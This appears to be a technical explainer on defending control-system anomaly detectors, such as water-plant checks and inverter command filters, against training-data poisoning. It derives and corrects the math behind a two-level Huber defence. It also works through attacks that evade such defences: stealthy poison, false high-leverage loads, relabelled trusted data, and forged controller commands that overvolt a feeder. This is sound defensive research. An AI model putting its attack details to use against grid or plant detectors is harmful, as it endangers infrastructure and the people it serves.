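Even with nine relations, the check misses 15 of the 35 SWaT attacks. The share of attack readings it detects rises from 10% to 82%, mostly because of one ten-hour attack. The five relations had missed that attack, and the researchers then loosened their criteria, so the better result partly reflects knowledge of the test data. On WADI, consumer demand is unmetered, and the software found no reliable tank relation. On a testbed with a boiler and a steam turbine, it found almost no usable relations, and the check admitted every batch.

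The check rejected none of the 25 honest portions of data from the three water datasets. It was less reliable against an attacker who knew the nine relations and adjusted the poisoned readings to fit them: 38 of 60 poisoned batches got through, compared with 3 before the adjustment. But the adjustment also weakened the poison, which by itself removed 55% of the damage. Rejecting the 22 batches that the check still caught raised the total to the 78% reported earlier. In one adjusted batch, a flow meter read −62 cubic metres an hour, which a simple check on valid ranges would probably have caught.

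The 78% sounds larger than it is because recall was low even without poisoning. When the server simply averaged the plants' updates, the detector trained by the honest plants alone had a recall of 0.198 on the targeted attack readings, so it missed about four in five of them. Poisoning lowered recall to 0.133, and the check brought it back to 0.186. The 78% also excludes runs in which poisoning lowered recall by less than one percentage point, which was nine of the 20 runs with simple averaging.

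A plant can prove that it passed the check without revealing its records. The proof takes 12 seconds and covers 32 randomly chosen readings out of 1,024. But a dishonest plant could submit honest data for the check and train on different data, or tamper with its update after training. Operators could also apply the same relations to live readings, as older monitoring systems do. The two stacked measures would miss the same attacks, because an attack that satisfies every relation in the training data also satisfies them in live readings.

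### Matching the defence to the plant

The choice usually depends first on whether the plant controls the detector's training. A plant that bought a finished detector can repair it or filter its inputs, but it cannot certify a training run it does not control. A plant that trains its own detector can choose a defence based on which data it trusts. The table includes the two-level defence for comparison.

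| Option | Access needed | Data needed | Computing | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filter | Training records | Often no clean data | Usually low | Poison that looks unusual; no evasion |
| Adversarial training | Control of training | Attack examples with correct labels | A search for the worst change to each record | Small input changes, and sometimes small triggers |
| Filter plus adversarial training | Training records and control of training | As for both measures | Both costs, plus tests with both attacks running | Both stages, but the measures may interfere |
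| PUD | Weights of the finished model | Small labelled set, which may contain some poison | Repeated fine-tuning | Backdoors and evasion in image classifiers; no guarantee |
| FullCert | Control of training | A known limit on changes to each value; some clean records help | Training on intervals, for small problems only | Tiny changes at both stages, with proof |
| Exact certification | Control of training, including the starting point and record order | A few hundred records at most in tests | An hour or more on a server | Worst-case poisoning of linear models; no evasion |
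| Physics check | Training records, or a proof from whoever holds them | A clean recording from a plant with metered flows | 12 seconds per proof if the records are secret | Poison that breaks a measured relation |
| Two-level defence | Control of training | Large suspect set and small trusted set | A nested optimisation problem | Both stages, in tests on a simulated feeder |

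## Building the two-level defence step by step

The two-level defence of ul Abdeen and colleagues protects inverters connected to a distributed energy resource management system (DERMS), a central controller that sets how much power each inverter supplies.

### The commands and the ways to forge them

*Integrated Optimal Dispatch, Restoration and Control for Microgrids* (Jain, 2024) describes the system's controller, which runs at a substation and receives readings from smart meters and inverters. Once a minute, it calculates how much active and reactive power each inverter should supply to keep voltages within limits while wasting as little solar power as possible. An inverter can raise the local voltage by injecting reactive power and lower it by absorbing reactive power.

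An intruder who alters commands in transit can order every inverter to stop supplying active power and inject maximum reactive power. In Jain's simulation of the 13-bus feeder, this pushed 43% of the nodes above safe voltage limits. The substation's voltage regulator and a capacitor bank then brought most of them back within limits.

Altering the controller's software does more damage. The altered controller first orders the inverters to lower the voltage. The voltage regulator responds by moving to a higher setting, and capacitor banks switch on to raise the voltage too. The controller then orders the inverters to raise the voltage as far as they can. In the simulation, every voltage exceeded 110% of its nominal value and some reached 120%, enough to damage computers and make the inverters disconnect.

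### Why the inverter has to judge the command

Jain's system protects commands in transit with a message authentication code, which the controller computes from the command, the time and a secret key. The code no longer matches if someone changes the command, and the time is wrong if someone replays an old one. Neither check helps when an intruder has altered the controller, because the controller then attaches a valid code to every malicious command.

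The inverter therefore has to judge whether the command itself makes sense. It could predict what the command would do to the voltage, but that would take readings from the whole feeder, which would have to come through the central system. Jain settled on a linear formula that uses only local readings, and ul Abdeen and colleagues took over its four-term version for a solar inverter's active power. In shorter notation, that formula is

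expected command = a · x

where a holds the coefficients a₁ to a₄, and x holds the constant 1, the two local loads and the generation limit. Reactive power has a formula of its own. Jain's formula for a battery has five terms because charging and discharging have separate limits.

The formula can't be exact because it leaves out loads all over the feeder, which affect the best command for each inverter, so even genuine commands have residuals. When Jain set the threshold τ at 5% of an inverter's rated capacity, false alarms occurred at up to 10% of time points. At 25% the rate fell to 0.04%, but a higher threshold also lets larger forgeries through. Jain chose a threshold of 10%, and most inverters then detected the altered controller during the first stage of its attack. After an alarm, the inverter ignores the command and supplies active power only, so every false alarm takes some voltage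 control away from the grid.

Jain picked τ by hand and fitted the coefficients by least squares, the same method that gives the small detector its mean. A single false record can therefore shift the coefficients a lot. The two-level defence changes both the fitting method and the way τ is chosen.

### A suspect set and a trusted set

The defence fits its model to the suspect set and tunes it on the trusted set. In the experiments of ul Abdeen and colleagues, the two sets look like this:

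- The suspect set has 1,000 unlabelled records. Each contains the inputs xᵢ and the command pᵢ that the inverter received.
- The trusted set has 200 records, each with a label yᵢ that is +1 for an attack and −1 for a normal command. One record in five is an attack.

The method uses the small trusted set only to choose two settings, τ and the penalty λ introduced below. It treats only the recorded commands as suspect and assumes the loads and generation limits are correct.

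### The inner level: a correction for every record

The inner level gives every suspect record a correction, δᵢ, which estimates how much of the recorded command is false. It solves

minimise ½ Σ (a · xᵢ − pᵢ + δᵢ)² + λ Σ |δᵢ| over a and δ

The corrected command is pᵢ − δᵢ, and the first sum measures how well the formula fits the corrected commands. Without the second sum, any coefficients could fit perfectly, because setting δᵢ = pᵢ − a · xᵢ makes the first sum zero. The second sum therefore adds λ times the absolute size of each correction, which is called an L1 penalty. Raising λ makes corrections rarer.

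For fixed coefficients, we can work out each correction separately. Let r = a · x − p be the signed residual of one record, so that the detector's residual is |r|. The record adds ½(r + δ)² + λ|δ| to the total. There are two cases.

- If |r| is at most λ, the best correction is zero. A small correction would reduce the squared term at a rate of |r| and cost λ, so it would not pay. The record adds ½r².
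- If |r| is greater than λ, a correction pays until the remaining misfit has shrunk to λ. Its size is |r| − λ. The record adds ½λ² + λ(|r| − λ), which equals λ|r| − ½λ².

Together, these two expressions are the Huber loss, which is quadratic up to the cut-off λ and linear beyond it. The inner level therefore gives the same coefficients as

minimise Σ H(a · xᵢ − pᵢ; λ) over a

where H is the Huber loss. The 1,000 corrections have dropped out, and only four unknowns remain.

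Statisticians knew of this equivalence long before anyone used it here. *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression* (2010) proves it for linear regression, and *Familial inference* (Thompson, Forbes and colleagues, 2022) derives it for a list of plain numbers.

The slope of the Huber loss shows how hard each record pulls on the model. The pull is |r| up to the cut-off, as in least squares, and stays at λ beyond it, however false the record is.

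This works only if the penalty is on the absolute sizes of the corrections. *Robust Data Fusion via Subsampling* (2025) also derives the loss that results from penalising squared corrections. That loss is proportional to r², so with a single dataset the fitted model would be the same as in ordinary least squares.

### The small detector with a Huber fit

The small detector's records are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and the false 5.0. Let λ be 0.5. The model is a single number, a, and its only input is the constant 1. Suppose that only the record of 5.0 lies beyond the cut-off. At the minimum, the pulls of the four records cancel:

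(a − 0.9) + (a − 1.0) + (a − 1.1) − λ = 0

This gives a = 1 + λ/3, or 1.167, compared with 2.0 for least squares. The normal records lie at most 0.267 from 1.167 and the false one lies 3.833 from it, so the assumption was right.

The correction for the false record is 3.833 − 0.5 = 3.333, which lowers the recorded 5.0 to 1.667. The mean of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.667 is again 1.167.

With τ at 0.3, the detector accepts commands from 0.867 to 1.467. All three normal commands pass, so the operator has no reason to raise τ. The forged command of 3.0 from the earlier joint attack raises an alarm. Making the false record more extreme would not help the attacker. If it were 50 instead of 5, the Huber fit would still be 1.167, while the mean would be 13.25.

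The false record still has some effect because the L1 penalty makes each correction smaller by λ. The record is 4.0 above the typical command, but the correction is only 3.33. As a result, a forged command of 1.4, which the detector trained on clean data would have stopped, now has a residual of only 0.233 and passes.

### The outer level: choosing λ and τ together

Lowering τ cannot fix this, because at λ = 0.5 the normal command of 0.9 has a larger residual (0.267) than the forged command of 1.4 (0.233). Any τ low enough to stop the forgery also raises an alarm on the normal command. The next table shows the results for other values of λ.

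| λ | Fitted model | Residual of normal 0.9 | Residual of forged 1.4 | Can any τ separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1.167 | 0.267 | 0.233 | No |
| 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | No |
| 3 or more | 2.00 | 1.10 | 0.60 | No |

Thompson and colleagues explain that the Huber fit moves from the median to the mean as λ rises. A low λ works best in this example, but it also makes the fit less sensitive to genuine variation in the data, and nobody knows in advance how much of the suspect set is false.

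Ul Abdeen and colleagues point out that earlier work set λ by hand. *Robust Estimation of Regression Models with Potentially Endogenous Outliers* (2024) describes the freedom to choose it from data as an advantage of the L1 form, although its simulations found large biases when the errors were related to the inputs. An analyst would usually choose the λ that predicts new data best. The two-level defence instead chooses the λ and τ that best separate attacks from normal commands in the trusted set:

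minimise L(λ, τ) = Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(|rᵢ| − τ))) over λ and τ,

where rᵢ = ā(λ) · xᵢ − pᵢ and ā(λ) is the solution of the inner problem

The sum runs over the trusted set, and |rᵢ| − τ is positive when the detector raises an alarm. Each term is small when |rᵢ| is far above τ for an attack, or far below τ for a normal command. This is the logistic loss. Counting the detector's mistakes would be more direct, but the count stays constant for most small changes in λ and τ and then jumps, so it can't be used to decide which way to adjust them.

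### The algorithm

The search alternates between the two levels:

1. Choose starting values for λ and τ, a step size for each (β_λ and β_τ) and a number of rounds, K.
2. Solve the inner problem on the suspect set with the current λ. This gives the coefficients.
3. On the trusted set, calculate how fast L changes as τ changes and as λ changes.
4. Subtract β_τ times the first rate from τ, and β_λ times the second from λ.
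5. Go back to line 2 until K rounds are complete.
6. Return the coefficients from the last fit, with the τ that was in use at that fit.

Line 6 matters because the algorithm must return the coefficients with the τ used to fit them. The last round ends by updating τ without refitting the model, so the algorithm does not return that new value.

All of this runs before deployment. Only four coefficients and τ go to the inverter, which does the same calculation as in Jain's system.

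The published algorithm has no safeguard against a step that takes λ below zero. If λ became negative, the penalty would reward corrections, and the inner problem would have no minimum. An implementation should keep λ from falling below a small positive value or search over log λ instead.

### How the outer loss changes with each setting

Line 3 needs two derivatives. To write them compactly, give each trusted record a weight

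sᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(yᵢ(|rᵢ| − τ)))

The weight lies between 0 and 1 and is above one half when the detector gives the wrong verdict. The derivatives are then

∂L/∂τ = Σ yᵢsᵢ

∂L/∂λ = −Σ yᵢsᵢ sign(rᵢ) xᵢ · ∂ā/∂λ

The derivative for τ is simple because τ does not affect the fit. Raising τ increases the loss on attacks and reduces the loss on normal commands. λ affects the outer loss only through the coefficients, so its derivative contains ∂ā/∂λ, the implicit gradient. This gradient measures how the fitted coefficients would change if the defender changed λ slightly and refitted the model.

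The L1 penalty is awkward here because |δ| has a corner at zero, where it has no derivative. The Huber form avoids the problem. Sort the suspect records into three groups:

- I₁ contains records with |r| < λ, which lie within the cut-off.
- I₂ contains records with r ≤ −λ, whose commands are far above the expected ones.
- I₃ contains records with r ≥ λ, whose commands are far below the expected ones.

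At the solution of the inner problem, the pulls of all the records cancel, as they did in the small example:

Σ over I₁ of (ā · xᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ − λ(Σ over I₂ of xᵢ − Σ over I₃ of xᵢ) = 0

This condition has to hold for every λ, so its derivative with respect to λ is also zero. For a change too small to move any record into another group, that means

A × ∂ā/∂λ − (Σ over I₂ of xᵢ − Σ over I₃ of xᵢ) = 0

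where A is the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over I₁. Solving for the implicit gradient gives

∂ā/∂λ = A⁻¹(Σ over I₂ of xᵢ − Σ over I₃ of xᵢ)

A higher λ gives the records outside the cut-off more influence on the model. Records in I₂ raise the expected command and those in I₃ lower it, while A measures how strongly the records in I₁ limit these shifts. If an attacker has falsified equally many commands upwards and downwards at similar loads, the two sums nearly cancel and λ has little effect.

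In the small example, I₁ has three records, I₂ has one and I₃ has none, so the gradient is 1/3. This matches the table above, where raising λ by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.6, raises the fit by about a third as much, from 1.167 to 1.200.

This kind of derivative was impractical for an attacker poisoning an autoencoder, which has tens of thousands of weights. Here there are only four coefficients, so A is a four-by-four matrix, however many records the suspect set contains.

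### Two errors in the printed formulas

The theorem that ul Abdeen and colleagues print has an extra factor of λ:

∂ā/∂λ = λA⁻¹(Σ over I₂ of xᵢ − Σ over I₃ of xᵢ)

The factor doesn't follow from their proof, which contains the balance condition above. Thompson and colleagues independently derive the gradient for plain numbers and get no such factor. Their gradient is the number of records above the cut-off range minus the number below it, divided by the number within it. The general formula in *Implicit Differentiation for Fast Hyperparameter Selection in Non-Smooth Convex Learning* (Bertrand, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2021) also gives the gradient without the factor.

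At λ = 0.5, the printed theorem gives 1/6 instead of 1/3. Since λ is positive, the search still moves λ in the right direction, but the step is too short when λ is below 1 and too long when it is above 1. The printed expression would be correct as the derivative with respect to the logarithm of λ. Bertrand and colleagues write their penalties as exponentials, which also keeps them positive, but ul Abdeen and colleagues' algorithm updates λ itself.

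The other error is in the sign function, which they define as 1 when r is zero or positive and 0 otherwise. For a negative r it should be −1, because |r| falls as r rises towards zero. With the printed definition, every trusted record whose command is higher than expected, including the forged 1.4, drops out of the derivative for λ.

For example, suppose the small detector's trusted set contains the normal command of 0.9 and the forged command of 1.4. One round starts from λ = 0.5 and τ = 0.3, with both step sizes at 1. The derivative for τ is 0.025 in every version, so τ falls to 0.275, but the new value of λ depends on the version.

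| Version of the formulas | ∂L/∂λ | New λ | New fit | Residual of 1.4 | Alarm at 1.4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors corrected | 0.336 | 0.164 | 1.055 | 0.345 | Yes |
| Extra factor λ only | 0.168 | 0.332 | 1.111 | 0.289 | Yes |
| Wrong sign function only | 0.164 | 0.336 | 1.112 | 0.288 | Yes |
| As printed | 0.082 | 0.418 | 1.139 | 0.261 | No |

With the corrected formulas, one round stops the forgery without a false alarm at 0.9. Further rounds bring λ to about 0.15 and τ to about 0.25. Lowering λ beyond that leaves the fit at 1.05. The detector then accepts commands from 0.80 to 1.30, close to the 0.70 to 1.30 it accepted before the poisoning. This trusted set has equal numbers of attacks and normal commands. If it had more normal commands than attacks, the outer loss would push τ higher.

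The sign error in the printed formulas only slows the search in this case, but it can also reverse the search's direction. If the trusted set consisted of two attacks, 0.6 and 1.4, the correct derivative for λ at the same starting point would be 0.028. With the printed sign function it is −0.145, so the search would raise λ when it should lower it.

The 2025 version of the paper repeats both errors. It is unclear whether the code ul Abdeen and colleagues used in their experiments also contains them. Anyone writing new code can find such errors by changing λ slightly, refitting the model and comparing the change in L with the formula.

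### When the inner problem has only one solution

The search also assumes that each λ gives a unique set of coefficients, ā(λ). Ul Abdeen and colleagues argue that the solution is unique because the squared term makes the inner problem strongly convex. The problem is convex, so all its minima are equally low, but it is not strongly convex in the coefficients and the corrections together.

In the small example, raising a by 0.1 and lowering every δ by 0.1 leaves a + δ unchanged, so the squared term does not change. Only the penalty changes, and it is piecewise linear. The total therefore is not strongly convex, because strong convexity requires it to curve upwards in every direction.

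When λ is very low, the solution may not be unique. At λ = 0.02, every fit from 1.02 to 1.08 gives the same loss, because all four records are beyond the cut-off and 0.9 and 1.0 pull the model down as hard as 1.1 and 5.0 pull it up.

The missing condition is that A must be invertible, which the theorem on the implicit gradient assumes. If A is invertible at one solution, that solution is the only one. In practice, the records within the cut-off must vary enough to determine all four coefficients. A suspect set recorded only at night would fail, because the solar generation limit would always be zero and the data could not determine a₄. Bertrand and colleagues require a similar condition for a wider class of problems, along with another that they describe as hard to check in advance.

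Even when the solution is unique, the implicit gradient jumps whenever a record crosses the cut-off. In the small example, it is 0 just below λ = 0.15, 1/3 from there to λ = 3, and 0 above that. Between jumps the fit changes linearly, so a jump does little harm as long as the steps are small.

### Searching without the gradient

Bertrand and colleagues note that outer problems of this kind are generally not convex. Gradient descent can therefore stop at a λ that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, and the result may depend on where the search began. Ul Abdeen and colleagues do not report their starting values or step sizes.

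A grid search is a practical alternative because there are only two settings to choose. The engineer tries a few hundred values of λ, fits the model for each and then finds the best τ, which is easy because the outer loss is convex in τ for a fixed model. This takes more fits than a short gradient search, but each fit has only four coefficients. The method also needs no implicit gradient, so neither printed error can affect it.

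An exact search may also be possible. Thompson and colleagues give a routine for plain numbers that finds the Huber fit for every λ in at most n − 1 steps, where n is the number of records. They report that it extends to linear models, because the coefficients still change linearly with λ between jumps.

The implicit gradient becomes more useful as the number of settings grows, for example if an engineer wants a separate λ for each season or data source. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of settings, but computing the gradient for all the settings still takes only one fit per round.

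## Where the two-level defence goes wrong

The two-level defence worked in the small example because the false record of 5.0 was far from the honest ones, its input was correct, and the trusted set contained the forgery the attacker wanted to send. An attacker can try to break each of these conditions. The defence can also fail without an attacker if the engineer records power in the wrong units.

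### Poison that looks normal

Suppose the attacker adds a record of 1.6 instead of 5.0, and λ is still 0.5. The mean of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.6 is 1.15. All four lie within 0.5 of it, so the Huber fit is the mean, and the correction δ for the false record is zero. The false 5.0 moved the fit to 1.167, so the much less conspicuous 1.6 does almost as much damage.

With a single false record, lowering λ still helps. At λ = 0.1 the fit is 1.05, whether the false record is 1.6 or 5.0. Lowering λ stops working when there are many moderate false records. Suppose the honest commands are spread evenly from 0.9 to 1.1, and false commands of 1.2 make up 30% of the suspect set. The median of the whole set is about 1.04 and the mean is 1.06. Every λ gives a fit roughly between these two values, so none brings the fit back to 1.0.

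Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, argue that attackers can often afford many false records. Sensors and industrial equipment tend to come from a few suppliers, so an attacker who can compromise one device can compromise others like it at little extra cost. The researchers' simulated attacker trades damage against the risk of detection:

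maximise α × L(V, w\*) − (1 − α) × R(P) over P,

where w\* is the model fitted to D ∪ P

D is the clean training data and P is the poison. L(V, w\*) is the fitted model's squared error on clean validation data, and R is the risk of detection. The attacker cares only about damage when α is 1 and mostly about stealth when it is 0.1.

To calculate R, the attacker makes two copies of the regression line fitted to clean data and shifts one up and the other down by the typical size of a clean residual. R is the poison's squared error from the upper line multiplied by its squared error from the lower one. R is zero when a whole batch of poison lies on one of the two lines. Each poisoned record then looks like ordinary scatter, but together they shift the model in the same direction.

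The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence. The tests covered poisoning rates of up to 45% on four datasets, none of them from a control system.

| Dataset | Training records | Inputs per record | Trusted records, for the one defence that uses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan interest rates | 3,361 | 88 | 101 |
| Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 | 48 |
| Boston house prices | 253 | 13 | 8 |
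| Household appliance energy use | 9,868 | 16 | 296 |

The first experiments covered three existing defences on linear regression: a Huber fit, TRIM, which repeatedly refits the model to the records with the smallest errors, and SEVER, which removes records that have an unusual influence on the model. The Huber fit did poorly on every dataset except appliance energy use. Against the stealthiest attacks (α = 0.1), most of the defences gave a larger prediction error than no defence. Some also gave a larger error at α = 1, and helped there only when the share of poison was low, for example below 15%.

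Part of this comes from the test settings. The researchers made the filtering defences discard 40% of the records, however many were false. When the poison is mild, discarding so many true records may do more harm than the poison. This does not explain the Huber results, because a Huber fit discards nothing. But the researchers did not test a Huber fit whose λ was tuned to detect attacks in a trusted set, so the two-level defence might do better than these results suggest. Ul Abdeen and colleagues' own experiments do not show whether it does when the poison is mild, because they changed the poisoned commands by at least 40%.

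### BayesClean and a simpler check

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a different filter, BayesClean. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a standard deviation as well as a value. The standard deviation combines the noise in the data with the uncertainty about the coefficients, and it grows when poison does not follow the clean pattern. BayesClean accepts records within 0.5 standard deviations of their predictions, flags those between 0.5 and 1.5 for inspection, and rejects the rest. In their experiments, the researchers also rejected the flagged records.

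For the records 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.6, the standard deviation is about 0.35. BayesClean would keep 1.0 and 1.1 and drop the other two, one of which is false and the other honest. Refitting would then give 1.05.

In a synthetic example, TRIM began to fail at about 24% poison, even though the researchers gave it the number of false records. BayesClean still worked at 30%. On the four datasets, BayesClean beat most other defences once poison exceeded 20% to 30%, including against stealthy attacks, and was competitive with them at lower levels. It needs neither a trusted set nor an estimate of the amount of poison. DUTI, which uses a trusted set, also did well except on the Boston data, where it had only eight trusted records.

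BayesClean's narrow band could be a problem in a plant. If residuals are normally distributed, only about 38% of honest records lie within 0.5 standard deviations, so rejecting the flagged records too would discard most of the honest data.

The published rule also contains a mistake. It accepts a record y if |y| ≤ |μ + cσ|, where μ is the prediction, σ is its standard deviation and c is 0.5. This does not measure how far y is from the prediction, so a command of 0 would always pass, even with μ at 1.0. New code should test |y − μ| ≤ cσ, which matches the researchers' description.

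The two-level defence could detect some stealthy poison with data it already has. Its outer loss ignores the sign of each trusted residual. If the fit is right, the signed residuals of normal trusted commands should average about zero. In the example with 30% false commands of 1.2, they would average at least 0.04. With 160 normal trusted commands, that is about nine times the standard error, so chance could hardly explain it.

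### False loads instead of false commands

The inner level corrects only the recorded commands, but someone who can rewrite the historian can change the loads and generation limits too.

Suppose a detector has one coefficient, so that the expected command is a × load. Nine honest records have a load of 1 and a command of 1, which gives a slope of 1. The attacker adds one record with a load of 100 and a command of 0. With λ at 0.5, the pulls balance when

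100 × 100a = 9 × 0.5

so the slope falls to 0.00045. The false record now has a residual of only 0.045 and gets no correction. Each honest record has a residual of almost 1 and gets a correction of about 0.5. The defence has flagged the nine honest records and accepted the false one.

Ordinary least squares would give a slope of 0.0009, so the Huber fit does slightly worse. Changing λ cannot help, because no value of λ raises the slope above 0.0009. A record's pull on a coefficient is its residual multiplied by its input, and the Huber loss limits only the residual. Statisticians call a record with such an extreme input a high-leverage point.

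The attack in this example is easy to notice. The detector predicts a command near zero at every ordinary load, so it fits the normal commands in the trusted set very badly. Another warning sign is that the inner level corrects most of the suspect records. A subtler attacker would use less extreme loads and more records.

Range checks are the obvious first defence, and by bounding the inputs they make λ effective again. A recorded load should not exceed what the local connection can carry, and a generation limit should not exceed the inverter's rated capacity. If such a check had limited the attacker to a load of 3 instead of 100, the slope would have been 0.83, and lowering λ to 0.1 would then have raised it to 0.97.

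An attacker can also falsify inputs after deployment to make a forged command look right. The formula multiplies the active load by a₂, so changing that reading by d shifts the expected command by a₂ × d.

### Residuals in the wrong units

The logistic loss in the outer level has a fixed width, so a residual 0.4 above the threshold counts as a narrow margin and one 8 above it as a wide margin, whatever the units. Changing the unit of power can therefore change which attacks the detector catches.

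Suppose 80% of the trusted commands are normal, with residuals of 0.1, and 20% are attacks, with residuals of 0.5. Any τ between 0.1 and 0.5 separates them perfectly. But the outer loss is lowest where

0.8 / (1 + exp(τ − 0.1)) = 0.2 / (1 + exp(0.5 − τ))

which gives τ ≈ 1.57. No trusted command has a residual that large, so no alarm ever sounds, although accuracy is still 80%.

If the engineer multiplies all the residuals by 20, they become 2 and 10. The best τ is then about 6.7, between the two groups, and the detector catches every attack. In this example, any factor above about 4.9 is enough.

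The failure is plausible in practice because power engineers often express quantities as fractions of a rated value, so commands and residuals tend to be below 1. It can also be confusing to diagnose, because if the search starts from τ = 0.3, the detector is perfect at first and gets worse the longer the search runs. The signs are a τ above every residual in the trusted set and zero recall on the trusted attacks.

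One fix is to divide |r| − τ by a width, s, inside the loss. Setting s to 0.05 has the same effect as multiplying the residuals by 20. Another fix is to give attacks and normal commands equal total weight, which puts τ at 0.3 in this example, whatever the units. An engineer using a grid search can avoid the problem by choosing λ and τ directly from the counts of missed attacks and false alarms. Rescaling the commands themselves also requires rescaling λ, because λ is measured in the same units.

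### What a trusted set can and cannot do

There is good evidence for tuning a model on trusted data when the training data may be poisoned. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, tested this on image classifiers that separate two classes, such as handwritten 0s and 8s. Their λ is not the cut-off of a Huber loss. It sets how strongly training penalises large model weights:

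training loss + ½ × exp(λ) × |w|²

A higher λ keeps the weights smaller, which limits how far poison can move the model, but in the two-level defence a lower λ limits the poison.

The researchers trained on 5,000 images, poisoned up to 35% of them, and kept 500 or 1,000 trusted images to choose λ. With no penalty, the attack greatly increased the error. A large fixed penalty resisted the attack but made the classifier worse when there was no poison. When λ was chosen on the trusted images, the error was low without poison and rose only moderately with it. The chosen λ increased with the amount of poison and then levelled off, so no single value fixed in advance would have worked as well.

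The simulated attacker could read the trusted images but not change them. This suggests that a trusted set can still help after it has leaked, as long as nobody alters it. It also explains why more trusted data did not always help, since the attacker designs the poison against the same images and a larger set can make it work better on new images. With λ tuned, smaller trusted sets gave lower errors on two of the three image collections and higher errors on the third.

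An attacker who can change the trusted set controls both λ and τ without needing to touch the suspect set. In the small detector, the trusted set contains the normal command of 0.9 and the forged 1.4. If the attacker relabels 1.4 as normal, the trusted set no longer contains any attacks, so raising τ always lowers the outer loss, and the search raises it without limit. The loss is also lower at a λ of 0.45, which makes the two residuals equal, than at 0.15, which would have separated them.

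In a larger trusted set, a few wrong labels may do little harm. Suppose the set has 160 normal commands with residuals of 2 and 40 attacks with residuals of 10. If the attacker relabels 19 of the attacks as normal, τ rises from 6.7 to 9.9 and the detector still catches attacks of that size. If the attacker relabels 20, a tenth of the whole set, τ rises just above 10 and the detector misses them all. This calculation holds the model fixed. Real residuals would vary, so the change would be less sudden.

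Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, measured how contamination affects five other defences that rely on trusted data. Ming Jin and Ruoxi Jia, two of the researchers, also worked on the two-level defence.

| Defence | What the score measures | False records in the trusted set | Score with a clean trusted set | Score with a contaminated one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Poisoned images found (higher is better) | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.11% |
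| MNTD | Telling poisoned models from clean ones (chance is 50%) | 10 of 1,000 | 99.92% | 62.78% |
| Neural Cleanse | Backdoor success after repair (lower is better) | 30 of 1,000 | 18.83% | 62.67% |
| I-BAU | Backdoor success after repair (lower is better) | 8 of 1,000 | 12.58% | 81.82% |
| MW-Net | Accuracy after training on partly wrong labels (higher is better) | 20 of 100 | 91.18% | 81.84% |

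Zeng and colleagues conclude that these defences deteriorate dramatically with less than 1% contamination, but in their results only I-BAU does so below 1%. MW-Net, which also uses trusted data to guide training, still beat the 69.99% accuracy of an undefended model when a fifth of its trusted labels were wrong. The two-level defence might degrade as gradually as MW-Net, since it uses only two numbers from the trusted set, but nobody appears to have tested this.

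Checking records by hand can miss poisoned ones. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite an earlier test in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisoned images when the attacker had altered the picture but left the label correct. The figure may not apply to plants, because a control engineer can compare a record with maintenance logs and other meters. But a command that is only slightly wrong would be hard for anyone to spot.

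Han and colleagues' method uses a small set of checked examples, some clean and some known to be poisoned. It compares every training image with them and removes those that most resemble the poisoned ones. On one image collection, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images that worked without a trigger, while discarding less than 2% of the training data. A plant that has already found some poisoned records could try the same approach.

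A trusted set can also be unpoisoned but unrepresentative. Han and colleagues found that the spread of clean examples across classes mattered more than their number. For an inverter, the equivalent is probably a spread across seasons, times of day and load levels. The attacks in the trusted set need to be representative too. If they are all much larger than the ones an intruder would send, the outer level can set τ to a value that lets the smaller ones through.

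### An attacker who answers the defence

The outer level measures evasion on the attacks in the trusted set, which stay the same as λ and τ change. A real attacker, however, can choose a new command after the defender has set λ and τ.

Suppose the trusted set for the small detector contains a normal command of 0.9 and a forged one of 0.6. The false 5.0 is in the suspect set, λ is 0.5, τ is 0.3 and the fit is 1.167. The detector accepts 0.9 and raises an alarm at 0.6, so it classifies both trusted commands correctly. But it also accepts 1.4, which is as far from the correct command of 1.0 as 0.6 is. The poison has moved the fit upwards, and an attacker who knows this will forge commands above 1.0.

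For a fixed model, the best forgery is easy to find. Suppose a forged command does harm only if it differs from the correct command c by at least m, and the model's expected command is wrong by b. The attacker sends a command that differs from c by exactly m, in the direction of the model's error. Its residual is m − |b| if |b| < m. A defender who knows the correct command for each trusted record can use m − |b| in the outer loss instead of the recorded attack's residual.

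The hard part is that a coordinated attacker also chooses the poison that determines b. Protecting against that attacker means solving a problem with three levels:

minimise over λ and τ the [ maximum over P and q of F(ā, τ, q) ],

where ā is the a that minimises Σ H(a · x − p; λ) over the records in D ∪ P

- At the top level, the defender chooses λ and τ.
- At the middle level, the attacker chooses the poison P and the forged commands q. P can contain at most k records, and each forged command must differ from the correct one by at least m.
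- At the bottom level, the defender's software fits the coefficients ā to the honest records D and the poison together.

F is the outer loss with q in place of the trusted attacks. The same attacker chooses p and q for the same purpose, and q doesn't affect the fit, so p and q can share a level.

The small detector can be solved by hand for k = 1 and m = 0.4. As long as the three honest records stay within the cut-off, one false record can move the fit by at most λ/3. The largest normal residual is then 0.1 + λ/3, and the smallest residual of a harmful forgery is 0.4 − λ/3. A threshold can separate them only if λ is below 0.45. The gap is widest at λ = 0.15, where the residuals are 0.15 and 0.35, and τ = 0.25 is halfway between them. The two-level search in the previous section reached about the same settings, but only because its trusted set happened to contain 1.4, the worst forgery for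 that poison.

With 1,000 records and four coefficients, there is no such shortcut. The attacker can choose which loads to pair with which false commands, and the damage has many local peaks, so a gradient search may miss the worst poison. The defender must guess k and repeat the search for every λ and τ considered, with another fit at every step.

Sato, Tanaka and Takeda (2021), in *A Gradient Method for Multilevel Optimization*, solved a related problem with three levels. The top level tunes the penalty on a regression model's weights, the middle level alters the training inputs to increase the model's error, and the bottom level fits the model. Their method replaces each of the two lower levels with a fixed number of gradient steps. They used 30 steps for the middle level and 3 for the bottom, so each update of the penalty takes about 90 fitting steps.

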